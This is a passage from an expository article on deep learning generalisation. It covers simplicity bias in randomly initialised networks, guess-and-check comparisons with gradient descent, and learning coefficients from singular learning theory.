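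Mingard and colleagues also set a limit on complexity and discarded every trained network whose function exceeded it. All the learners had their lowest error when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit was raised, the error of the uniform learner grew linearly, as the classical bound for N functions predicts, because ln N grows in proportion to the limit. The error of the network with σ_w = 1 hardly changed. That network's prior had much the same effect as a well-chosen limit on the model class, but did not require knowing the target's complexity.

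To separate the contribution of the architecture from that of the data, they used Bayes' rule. For a given training set S of m examples,

P(f | S) = P(S | f)·P(f) / P(S).

The prior P(f) depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the weights. The analysis covers only networks with no training errors, so the likelihood P(S | f) is 1 if f fits every training example and 0 otherwise. Its average over training sets is (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the fraction of all inputs that f gets wrong and m is the number of training examples. For a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, this is 0.35 with 10 examples and 0.001 with 64. The likelihood depends on the target function but not on the network.

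They then grouped functions by complexity K. For each K, they multiplied the prior probability of drawing a function of that complexity by the average likelihood of the five most accurate ones they had found. This approximation is crude, but it predicted the main features of the complexities that the trained networks reached, for both values of σ_w, three targets and several training set sizes.

Changing σ_w changes both the prior and the weights from which training starts, and large starting weights can themselves alter the bias of gradient descent. The drop in generalisation could therefore come from either effect. A prediction that uses only the prior and the data comes close for both networks, which makes it more likely that the prior is responsible.

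The evidence for images is less direct, because Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the likelihoods for such large systems. They trained tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found that error on new images increased with σ_w and with depth. Random networks with a larger σ_w also produced more complex labellings. When the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank, as it had for complex Boolean targets.

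### How activation functions set the level of complexity

The difference between ReLU and tanh raises the question of which parts of an architecture produce the bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined many untrained networks with two inputs, whose output they could display as a greyscale picture. They measured complexity as the average frequency of the waves that make up the picture, and checked the results against two other measures, including compression.

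The activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum, had a large effect on the complexity of the functions the networks computed, but the width of the network had none. ReLU networks almost always computed smooth, low-frequency functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers in language models do, increased complexity.

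Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, by adding up sine waves of fixed frequencies with adjustable strengths. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they found it practically useless. Training a neural network by gradient descent is therefore not enough for good generalisation.

A preference for simple functions can also stop a network from generalising. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label change more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the rule for 10, but for 7 and 4 they could fit the training examples perfectly and still failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations learned all three rules after the researchers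 multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for the harder rules. But some activations failed with any constant, so matching the network's overall level of complexity to the rule's isn't sufficient.

In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks with a strong bias toward simple functions relied on the colour. The digits were learned best by networks biased toward functions of intermediate complexity.

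The same components matter in language models. Teney and colleagues gave an untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, one random token (a unit of text) and let it generate 100 more, repeating this with 1,000 sets of random weights. The sequences were fairly compressible. They became more compressible when ReLU replaced the standard activation, and less compressible with tanh or sine.

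### From random to trained networks

All these experiments rely on stand-ins for Kolmogorov complexity. The Lempel–Ziv measure depends on the order of the inputs and misses some kinds of structure. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that networks could generalise on some non-random functions with the highest possible Lempel–Ziv complexity, so the networks' bias must reflect some regularity that the measure doesn't detect.

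The prior also depends on the scale of the weights, and it isn't obvious which scale represents a trained network. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the variance of the weights after SGD was about a tenth of what the Gaussian process calculations had assumed, and that the calculations predicted generalisation much less well when they used the measured variance. They suggest that SGD may reach better solutions than typical random draws that fit the data. Other researchers have argued that SGD behaves much like random sampling among the weight settings that fit the data, but Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko object in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that this argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, and does not directly apply to practical networks.

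Mingard and colleagues claim to explain only why networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. A general preference for simple functions is unlikely to explain these differences. For instance, it doesn't explain why Inception had far lower test error than the fully connected networks in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, since random ReLU networks of both kinds favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues also expect that much of the success of large language models comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

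It is also unclear how strongly the architecture's bias constrains training. Teney and colleagues took an architecture biased toward simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex one, and the solutions it reached were not complex. But Nakkiran and colleagues had found that when SGD started from a solution that fitted extra random labels, its performance on new data did not improve. Training can reach functions that random draws would almost never produce. If the labels of 50,000 images in ten classes are random, the chance that a randomly drawn network matches all of them is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, whatever its architecture, yet SGD fitted such labels in only a few times the usual training time.

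## Whether the training method or the architecture does the work

Researchers can test how much gradient descent contributes to generalisation by finding networks without it. They keep the same architecture and training data, draw parameter settings at random, discard any that get a training example wrong, and test the rest on new data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) call this procedure guess-and-check in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. If the resulting networks predict as well as trained ones, the architecture and data are enough to explain good generalisation, but if they predict worse, gradient descent also contributes.

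In the papaya network with 324 settings, 33 settings fit the two tasty papayas, so guess-and-check takes about ten draws.

Chiang and colleagues' volume hypothesis is that, among parameter settings with near-zero training error, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. Volume means probability under the distribution from which the settings are randomly drawn. The hypothesis can't hold for any architecture on every task, because whether a network generalises depends on the true labels of new examples. For example, if the true papaya rule is "orange or soft, but not both", then 94% by volume of the settings that fit the two papayas misclassify orange, soft ones. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the hypothesis as a consequence of the bias toward simple functions, which helps when the target is simple.

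Some researchers also use "volume hypothesis" for a claim about basins, the regions of low training loss around particular minima. For example, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, and Fan and colleagues, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, study the volume of such regions. When Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, the network with the worst test accuracy apparently had the largest basin for the 1% sample. Basin volume can explain where training ends up even when the volume hypothesis, as defined above, fails.

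### Gradient descent as a random sampler

In an early study, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared two training methods with random sampling on one function of seven yes-or-no inputs. Both methods, Adam and a variant of SGD, found each candidate function about as often as random sampling would, according to a Gaussian process estimate.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to standard two-class datasets. They identified each function with the list of labels it gives to a fixed test set. With 100 test images, there would be about 10³⁰ possible lists. They trained the same architecture between 10,000 and a million times from new random weights, stopped each run after the first pass with no training errors, and counted how often each list appeared. The frequencies estimate P_SGD(f | S), the probability that training on the set S leads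 to f.

Mingard and colleagues compared it with P_B(f | S), the probability that a random parameter setting computes f, given that it fits S. Random draws almost never fit a large training set, so the researchers estimated this probability with a Gaussian process as well. The two probabilities can differ because the first depends on how many starting points lead to f, and the second on how many settings compute f.

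The two probabilities were close for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, film reviews and an ionosphere dataset. Adam and three other variants of SGD gave similar results. P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the training data, and nearly all the functions that training found were in the tiny fraction with the highest P_B. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of the bias and that the optimiser has a second-order effect. For instance, batch size changed the probabilities under Adam, but adjusting the step size could compensate.

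This is strong evidence that training avoids functions that are extremely improbable under the prior. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because a factor of ten hardly shows on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude. If training made a labelling with 2% error ten times more likely and one with 4% error ten times less likely, the probabilities under training and under the prior would still correlate well, but the trained networks would make noticeably fewer mistakes.

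### Guess-and-check on very small training sets

Drawing networks at random avoids the Gaussian process approximation, but the number of draws needed quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. If each network labelled two-class examples by coin flip, it would take about 4.3 billion draws on average to find one that fit 32 examples.

Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They used a LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters. Guess-and-check drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. They showed that this network can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so the model class alone does not guarantee good test accuracy. Yet guess-and-check reached test accuracy close to SGD's and well above that of linear models. On larger training sets, they tried other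 methods without gradients, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. These also did about as well as SGD, but Chiang and colleagues accept that they don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

In their main comparison, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses. They rescaled each layer to a standard norm before computing the loss, because larger weights alone can lower it. They note that SGD would do much better without grouping networks by loss, because most guess-and-check networks have higher losses. But a low loss after rescaling means a wide margin, and gradient descent is known to favour wide margins, so the grouping removes part of the effect that the experiment was meant to measure.

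In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) also found that SGD's advantage over guess-and-check depended on the size of the starting weights. They used each method to collect 2,000 LeNets that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss nearly vanishes as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then become tiny, and SGD stalls with a narrow margin. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check's stayed about the same.

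Rescaling a layer of this network leaves every classification unchanged, so the large and small starting weights define the same prior over classifiers. A method that sampled from the posterior would have given the same accuracy in both cases, but SGD's accuracy differed by nearly 13 points. So in this setting the prior and the training data do not determine what SGD finds. Mingard and colleagues stopped training at the first perfect fit, whereas Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes, which gave SGD time to widen the margin. This difference may explain part of their disagreement.

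Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These already fitted the training images, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case, to about the level it reached from ordinary starting weights. A typical random fit evidently doesn't trap SGD the way Nakkiran and colleagues' starting point with extra random labels did.

Peleg and Hein then varied width and depth in a LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with up to 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. SGD improved as the networks got wider, while guess-and-check and the probability that a random network fits the data mostly stayed level. Extra layers made guess-and-check worse and SGD worse or no better. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but add that deeper networks can generalise well with enough data.

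### Counting networks with more data

*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (Yang et al., 2026) is more favourable to the volume hypothesis. Yang and colleagues used simulation methods from molecular dynamics to estimate how much volume belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance. The "entropy" in the title is the logarithm of this volume. Pakman and colleagues report that in many of Yang and colleagues' models, the volume at low training loss peaked at a test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

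Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very little data and Yang and colleagues much more, so they studied training sets of intermediate size. They restricted every weight to −1 or +1 so that volume could be measured by counting weight settings. Their base model, a convolutional network, has 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. They also studied a deeper model with one more convolutional layer and a wider model with twice as many units in its hidden fully connected layer. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, divided equally among ten classes.

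They counted with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to estimate how many states a system has at each energy. The algorithm keeps an estimate g of the number of networks with each combination of training and test accuracy. At every step it proposes flipping a few weights (between three and nine in these experiments) and accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(current combination) / g(proposed combination)).

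Suppose one combination has a thousand times as many networks as another. If g, the algorithm's estimate of these numbers, is correct, the algorithm accepts every proposed move from the common combination to the rare one but only one in a thousand in the other direction, so it spends equal time on each. The algorithm starts with equal estimates for all combinations. At each step, it multiplies the estimate for its current combination by a factor, initially 2.718, which makes it less likely to return there. Each time it has visited all combinations about equally often, it replaces the factor with its square root, until the factor is almost 1. The longest run took 645 hours.

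Almost all the networks that fit every training image have about the same test accuracy, so a network sampled at random from them would almost certainly have it too. For the base model on MNIST, this accuracy was 28.5% with 30 training images, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, it was 75.0%, compared with 88.5%. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate full-batch gradient descent was than random sampling, and the error of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

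| Dataset and model | Lead, 30 images | Lead, 300 images | Lead, 600 images | Error ratio, 30 images | Error ratio, 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
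| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes as the training set grows, which would reconcile the earlier results. In every case the advantage was smaller with 600 training images than with 30, but it never disappeared, and for the deeper model on MNIST it grew between 300 and 600 images.

Gradient descent's lead in percentage points also has to shrink eventually if both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of their errors avoids this problem, and on MNIST that ratio rose. Random sampling made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell for all three models. The data therefore support a shrinking advantage on Fashion-MNIST, but whether the advantage shrinks on MNIST depends on which measure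 is used.

When Pakman and colleagues trained with small batches, training's lead over random sampling was usually smaller. For the base model on MNIST with 600 images, it was 6.7 points instead of 13.5. The lead shrank because training with small batches reached only 81.7%, while random sampling did no better than before. In three of the six cases, the lead also grew slightly between 300 and 600 images.

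As the training set grew, the test accuracies of random networks that fit the data clustered more tightly around the most common value. Gradient descent still reached accuracies well above that value, so even with 600 training images, the networks it found were not typical of those that fit the data.

### Small networks inside large ones

These experiments leave open why random fits do so much better than chance. Suppose a fraction V of the parameter volume computes the true function, and call a setting bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs. As in the classical argument, the bad settings that fit n training examples take up at most e^(−εn) of the volume on average. The settings that compute the true function always fit. The chance that guess-and-check returns a bad setting is therefore at most e^(−εn)/V, which is below δ if

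n ≥ (ln(1/V) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is the classical bound for a class of N functions, with 1/V in place of N. In the small papaya network, "orange or soft" has V = 31/324, and the formula requires 54 examples for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. "Orange or soft, but not both" has V = 2/324 and requires 81 examples.

Nobody can calculate V directly for a realistic network. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, found a lower limit for it by embedding a small network in a large one. Suppose a network with w units in each of d layers computes the true function, and we want a network with W units in each of D layers to do the same. In each layer, w of the units can copy the small network. We switch the others off by giving them strongly negative constants and very small incoming weights from the copying units, so that max(0, ·) outputs zero.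 Any extra layers pass the values along unchanged.

A weight on the output of a switched-off unit multiplies zero, so its value doesn't affect the result. If w = 10 and W = 1,000, each matrix between two layers has a million weights, but only 10,000 of them are constrained to a particular range. The whole network has about wWD constrained weights. If each weight can take q values, each constraint divides the volume by at most q, so ln(1/V) is at most about wWD·ln q. The number of examples required therefore grows with the number of constrained weights rather than the total number.

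This count breaks down for continuous weights, because an exact value has zero volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve the problem by letting each constrained weight vary within a short interval, small enough that the output changes by at most a set tolerance. In their theorem, the weights come uniformly from the settings between −M and M (with M at least 1) that fit every training example to within τ. The theorem assumes that the small network matches the true function to within τ/2 everywhere. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction is off by more than τ on at most a fraction

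(C·wWD·ln q + ln(1/δ)) / n

of new inputs, where C depends on the number of inputs and outputs. Here q plays the part of the number of possible values per weight. If there are k inputs, each between −X and X, and τ is at most 1, then

ln q ≤ (d + 2)·ln(16MwD(kX + 2)/τ).

The factor d + 2 appears because small changes in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so the intervals may have to shrink exponentially with the depth of the small network. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is of order wdWD/n.

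For two inputs, one output, w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the small network has 260 parameters and the large one about 9 million, but wdWD is only 300,000. A classical guarantee for the whole model class would need a number of examples at least proportional to the large network's 9 million parameters. The new guarantee adapts to the smallest network that explains the data, even if that network's size is unknown.

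The bound is still far from practice. With 50,000 examples, 300,000/n is 6, which is useless as a limit on an error rate. Getting below 10% would take 3 million examples, even without the logarithms. If M = 1, X = 1 and τ = 0.01, the limit on ln q is about 67, and the requirement becomes 67 million examples times C. The bound also gets worse in proportion to W, whereas wider random networks did about as well as narrower ones in Peleg and Hein's experiments and better in those of Pakman and colleagues. No one knows how small a network could classify photographs well. Madhow and Wang say the main limitation of their work is its unrealistic learning rule, which draws uniformly from all the fits.

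The proof also allows for wrong labels by adding a part to the small network that memorises the m corrupted examples, which raises the error bound to order W(wD + m)d/n. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off as n grows, as the error does in tempered overfitting. But it levels off at no less than W times the fraction of wrong labels, so with W = 1,000 the bound is at least 1, and guarantees nothing, once one label in a thousand is wrong.

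### A case where gradient descent is needed

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study guess-and-check in matrix factorisation, the model that fills in missing papaya ratings by multiplying matrices. They prove that guess-and-check generalises worse as the intermediate matrices get wider, and that it can do worse than gradient descent, but that it generalises better as the number of layers grows.

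A table with two tasters and two varieties shows how this can happen. Suppose three of the ratings are 1, 2 and 3, with the 1 diagonally opposite the missing rating. If the width is one, every table the model can produce has rank one, so the missing rating must be 2 × 3 / 1 = 6. If the width is k, each rating is a sum of k products of random weights. With suitable scaling, the four ratings approach independent bell curves as k grows. In that limit, the missing rating doesn't depend on the three known ones, and guess-and-check fills it in at random. Gradient descent from small weights still tends to produce low-rank tables at any width.

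Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying random 2 × 2 matrices with bell-curve entries typically doubles the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller with each extra matrix. After ten layers, most of the resulting tables are very close to rank one, so the three known ratings nearly determine the fourth.

Peleg and Hein found that depth hurt random image classifiers and that width made little difference, so these theorems don't apply directly to them. One reason is that two tasters in the ratings table have no features in common, while two images of the same digit share many pixels. Even an infinitely wide random network tends to give similar images similar outputs, so guess-and-check can generalise from one to the other.

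### How the two biases share the work

The base model's results on MNIST give a rough idea of how much the training method and the architecture each contribute. Guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time. With 30 images, random sampling improved on guessing by 38% as much as gradient descent did, and with 600 images by 83% as much. By this measure, most of the accuracy at 600 images comes from the architecture and the training data. But gradient descent's error was 11.5%, compared with 25.0% for random sampling, and that difference would matter in almost any application.

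How much gradient descent contributes also depends on the scale of the starting weights and perhaps on how long training continues after the first perfect fit. The architecture seems to make many good solutions available, and gradient descent, when set up well, finds better ones than a typical random draw. This combination of biases fits the comparisons on small training sets better than either bias alone.

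It is unclear whether the division stays the same at realistic scale. Pakman and colleagues counted networks with at most about 152,000 weights, each with only two possible values, and 600 training images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Mingard and colleagues could handle larger training sets only by using an infinite-width approximation. Many large language models never fit their training data exactly, so testing the volume hypothesis on them would first require restating it for training losses well above zero.

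## Degeneracy and the effective number of parameters

When a large network behaves like a smaller one, many of its weights have no effect. This is why small networks take up so much volume in a large network's parameter space, and why the number of parameters is a poor guide to how complex a trained network is.

In the papaya network with 20 hidden units, many changes to the 81 parameters leave the function the same. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights doesn't change the function, so a setting can have 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, equivalent copies. The rescaling that undermines sharpness as a measure doesn't change the function either. Each of the 20 units can be rescaled separately, so at most 61 parameters can matter independently. If two units have the same incoming weights and constant, only the sum of their output weights affects the function. If a unit's output weight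 is zero, its other three parameters have no effect.

The essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* calls swapping and rescaling generic symmetries, because the architecture provides them at every parameter setting. Duplicated and switched-off units are non-generic, occurring only at settings where the network has more units than its function needs. They can therefore make some functions simpler than others within a single architecture. Sareen and colleagues note that, if we assume nothing about the activation function, the only ways to widen a network without changing its function are to duplicate units and to add units whose outputs cancel.

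### Regular and singular models

The Fisher information matrix I(w) measures how strongly small changes to the parameters w affect the probabilities that a model predicts. If s is the gradient of ln p(y|x, w) with respect to w, then I(w) is the average of ssᵀ over data drawn from the model. For any direction u, uᵀI(w)u is therefore the average of (u·s)², which is zero if a small step along u leaves every predicted probability unchanged to first order.

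*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix has full rank everywhere. Every other model is singular. The network v·max(0, ux) fails both conditions. At u = v = 1, raising u and lowering v by the same small amount keeps their product at 1 to first order, so the matrix has rank 1 instead of 2. At u = v = 0, changing either parameter alone has no effect, so the rank is 0.

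In a regular model, the expected loss near its minimum is shaped like a bowl, and with enough data the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best parameters. Classical formulas for model complexity rely on this shape. In a singular model, the loss can stay constant in some directions or rise more slowly than a quadratic. This is called degeneracy, and it makes the classical formulas fail.

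### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures degeneracy by how much of the parameter space is nearly optimal. Let K(w) be the excess loss, meaning the expected loss on new data minus the lowest value that any setting achieves. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose excess loss is below ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

for some positive constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. If we measure the volume only in a small ball around one solution, λ becomes the local learning coefficient.

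When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a setting this precisely. A solution with a small λ is therefore simple in the sense of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument for flat minima.

We can work out λ by hand for four simple losses, with each parameter between −1 and 1.

| Excess loss | Settings with excess loss below ε | Size at ε = 0.0001 | Size at ε = 0.000001 | λ | m |
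|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | w within ε^(1/2) of zero | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | w within ε^(1/4) of zero | 0.2 | 0.063 | 1/4 | 1 |
| a² + b² | a disc of radius √ε | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | ab within √ε of zero | 0.224 | 0.032 | 1/2 | 2 |

The last region is a cross along the two axes. In the quarter of the square where a and b are positive, a can go up to 1 when b is below √ε, and up to √ε/b otherwise. This gives an area of √ε + √ε·ln(1/√ε), and the four quarters together have an area of

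4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

For small ε, the logarithmic term dominates, so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. At ε = 0.0001, the cross has about 700 times the area of the disc, although both losses have two parameters.

When the excess loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their learning coefficients add. Each of the terms a² and b² contributes 1/2, for example, which gives the disc a λ of 1. A regular model with d parameters has a quadratic loss in every direction, so λ = d/2. The curvature affects only the constant c. In a singular model λ can be smaller, and 2λ serves as an effective number of parameters. (It differs from the measure with the same name that Curth and colleagues used, which was based on a model's predictions.)

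For more complicated losses, mathematicians look for new coordinates in which K is a product of powers. With a = u and b = uv, the loss a² + b² becomes u²(1 + v²), and the substitution stretches areas by a factor of |u|. A coordinate that appears in the loss to the power 2k and in the stretching factor to the power h gives a candidate value of (h + 1)/(2k) for λ. The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. In this example, u has k = 1 and h = 1, which gives λ = 1 again.

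Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates exist for every analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near each point), but finding them is very difficult for most networks. Since k and h are whole numbers, λ is always a fraction. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) defines the coefficient this way and takes the value for a whole model to be the smallest of its local values.

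### Simpler functions have smaller learning coefficients

In a singular model, λ depends on the function that generated the data. One example is a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·tanh(bx). We define K as half the average squared difference between f and the true function.

If the true function is zero, K is approximately a constant times a²b² near the origin, because tanh(bx) is close to bx. So λ is 1/2 and m is 2, as in the table. If the true function is tanh(x), the solutions are a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. At either solution, a small change in a alters the function by a multiple of tanh(x), and a small change in b alters it by a multiple of x/cosh²(x). These functions have different shapes, so the two changes cannot cancel. The loss is therefore quadratic in every direction, and λ is 1. The network has two effective parameters in this case, compared with one when the true function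 is zero and the hidden unit is unnecessary.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a formula that extends this to more units. The formula is an upper bound in general, but for tanh units with a single input it matches exact values from earlier work. The table shows λ for one and two units.

| True function | One hidden unit (2 parameters) | Two hidden units (4 parameters) |
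|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One unit | 1 | 5/4 |
| Two units | cannot fit | 2 |

A two-unit network can compute tanh(x) with one unit switched off completely (a = b = 0), which gives a local λ of 3/2. It can also use duplicate units, both with b = 1 and with output weights that add up to 1, which gives 5/4. Shifting output weight from one duplicate to the other has no effect on the function, so that direction adds nothing to λ. If both output weights are positive, the two values of b can move in opposite directions, by amounts inversely proportional to those weights, and the first-order changes in the function cancel. The loss then rises only as the fourth power of the movement, which adds 1/4. The other two directions add 1/2 each.

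Kurumadani compares the formula for spare units to shopping on a budget. Near zero, tanh(bx) is a sum of odd powers of bx. Each power is an item whose price is its exponent, so the prices are 1, 3, 5 and so on. With one input and one output, the budget is the number of spare incoming weights. The shopper buys the cheapest items first, can buy fractions of items, and can buy at most one item per spare output weight. The number of items bought is the spare units' contribution to 2λ. Two spare units give a budget of 2, which buys the first item and a third of the second, so 2λ is 4/3. With 100 spare units, the budget buys exactly ten items, since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100. When the true function is zero, this network of 200 parameters therefore has a λ of 5, compared with 100 for a regular model of the same size.

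Some symmetries do not favour simple functions. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, studies networks whose activation is a power, such as b·(ax)³. For this network, λ is 1/6 if the true function is zero and 1/2 if it is any other function the network can compute. The second value is less than 1 because multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the cube of that number leaves the function unchanged. This symmetry removes one parameter from the count for every nonzero function, so it can't make one of them simpler than another. Graziani shows that, in a broad class of such networks, λ falls below its usual value only where the rank drops further. It stays the same at singular points where the set of functions merely crosses itself.

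### What the Hessian misses

The Hessian of a²b² is zero at the origin, as it would be if neither parameter had any effect. The Hessian of w⁴ is also zero at w = 0. The second derivative at the minimum is therefore the same whether the loss rises as a fourth power in some direction or stays constant, but λ differs between the two cases.

Degeneracy also makes it hard to measure the volume around a minimum by fitting a paraboloid to the loss. If one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, the region where the paraboloid is within ε of its minimum is infinitely long. Adding a small constant κ to the eigenvalues makes the region finite, but its volume then scales with the wrong exponent. For the loss w⁴, the fitted region would extend √(2ε/κ) either side of zero, so its width would shrink as ε^(1/2) instead of ε^(1/4).

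Muta and Imaizumi prove that the rank of the Hessian of the expected loss is at most 2λ at any local minimum, if the loss is analytic. If the rank is r, we can choose coordinates in which the excess loss is a sum of r squares plus a non-negative remainder that depends only on the other coordinates. The squares alone would give λ = r/2. Adding the remainder can only shrink the region of low loss, so λ is at least r/2. The Hessian therefore gives a lower bound on the effective number of parameters, but may underestimate that number when the remainder matters.

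Unlike sharpness, λ doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. A smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse multiplies volumes near any solution by a factor between two positive constants, which can't alter the exponent. For instance, the rescaling of v·max(0, ux) that raised its sharpness from 2 to about 100 leaves λ at 1/2. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) uses similar reasoning to show that the prior doesn't affect λ, as long as the prior is positive around the solution.

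A reparametrisation can change λ if its inverse is not smooth. For example, if we replace a parameter w by t³, the model can express the same functions, but the loss w² becomes t⁶ and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The inverse here is the cube root, which is not smooth at zero. Two architectures with the same model class can therefore have different learning coefficients for the same function, so λ depends on how an architecture represents a function as well as on the function itself.

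### Exact values for linear networks

This effect of architecture is clear in a network that maps ten inputs to ten outputs by multiplying them by N matrices of size 10 × 10, with no activation functions. The product of the matrices can be any 10 × 10 matrix, whatever the value of N.

According to *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024), Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out λ for two matrices of any size in 2005. The two-matrix model is known as reduced-rank regression. Aoyagi later extended the result to any number of matrices. When all of them are k × k and the true matrix has rank r, the formula becomes

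λ = r(2k − r)/2 + (N + 1)(k − r)²/(4N) + q(N − q)/(4N),

where q is the remainder when k − r is divided by N. The first term is half the number of independent entries in a matrix of rank r. The other two come from the unused capacity, and disappear when r = k. For k = 10, λ has these values:

| Rank of true matrix | One matrix (100 parameters) | Two matrices (200 parameters) | Ten matrices (1,000 parameters) |
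|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| 5 | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A single matrix is a regular model, so λ is half its number of parameters whatever the true matrix is. With more matrices, λ is smaller when the true matrix has low rank, and the difference between ranks grows with depth even though the number of parameters rises tenfold. Gradient descent showed a similar preference for low rank in matrix factorisation, which also became stronger with depth, but here the preference comes from volume alone, without any training.

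The general bounds can be loose. For two matrices and a true rank of zero, Kurumadani's formula gives an upper bound of 50, while the exact value is 37.5.

As *From Global to Local* (2025) points out, Aoyagi's theorem gives only the smallest local value, without identifying which solutions have it or what λ is at the others. Muta and Imaizumi calculate three local values for a network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, which has 26 weights. The true matrix has rank 1, so one hidden unit is enough. The solutions differ in how the spare unit is switched off:

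| Weights of the spare unit | Hessian rank | 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights zero, outgoing weights not | 14 | 14 |
| Outgoing weights zero, incoming weights not | 21 | 21 |
| Both zero | 12 | 14 |

All three settings compute the same function. Computing it with the needed unit fixes 12 numbers. Keeping the spare unit off at its inputs fixes two more, because it has three incoming weights and the other unit can compensate for a change in one direction. Keeping it off at its outputs instead fixes nine more, because it has ten outgoing weights and the other unit can again compensate in one direction. When both sets of weights are zero, the spare unit contributes nothing to the Hessian but still contributes to 2λ.

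A local learning coefficient is a property of a particular parameter setting. Two training runs can find the same function, and so make identical predictions on new data, even if one ends at a more degenerate solution than the other.

### A bound on the generalisation gap

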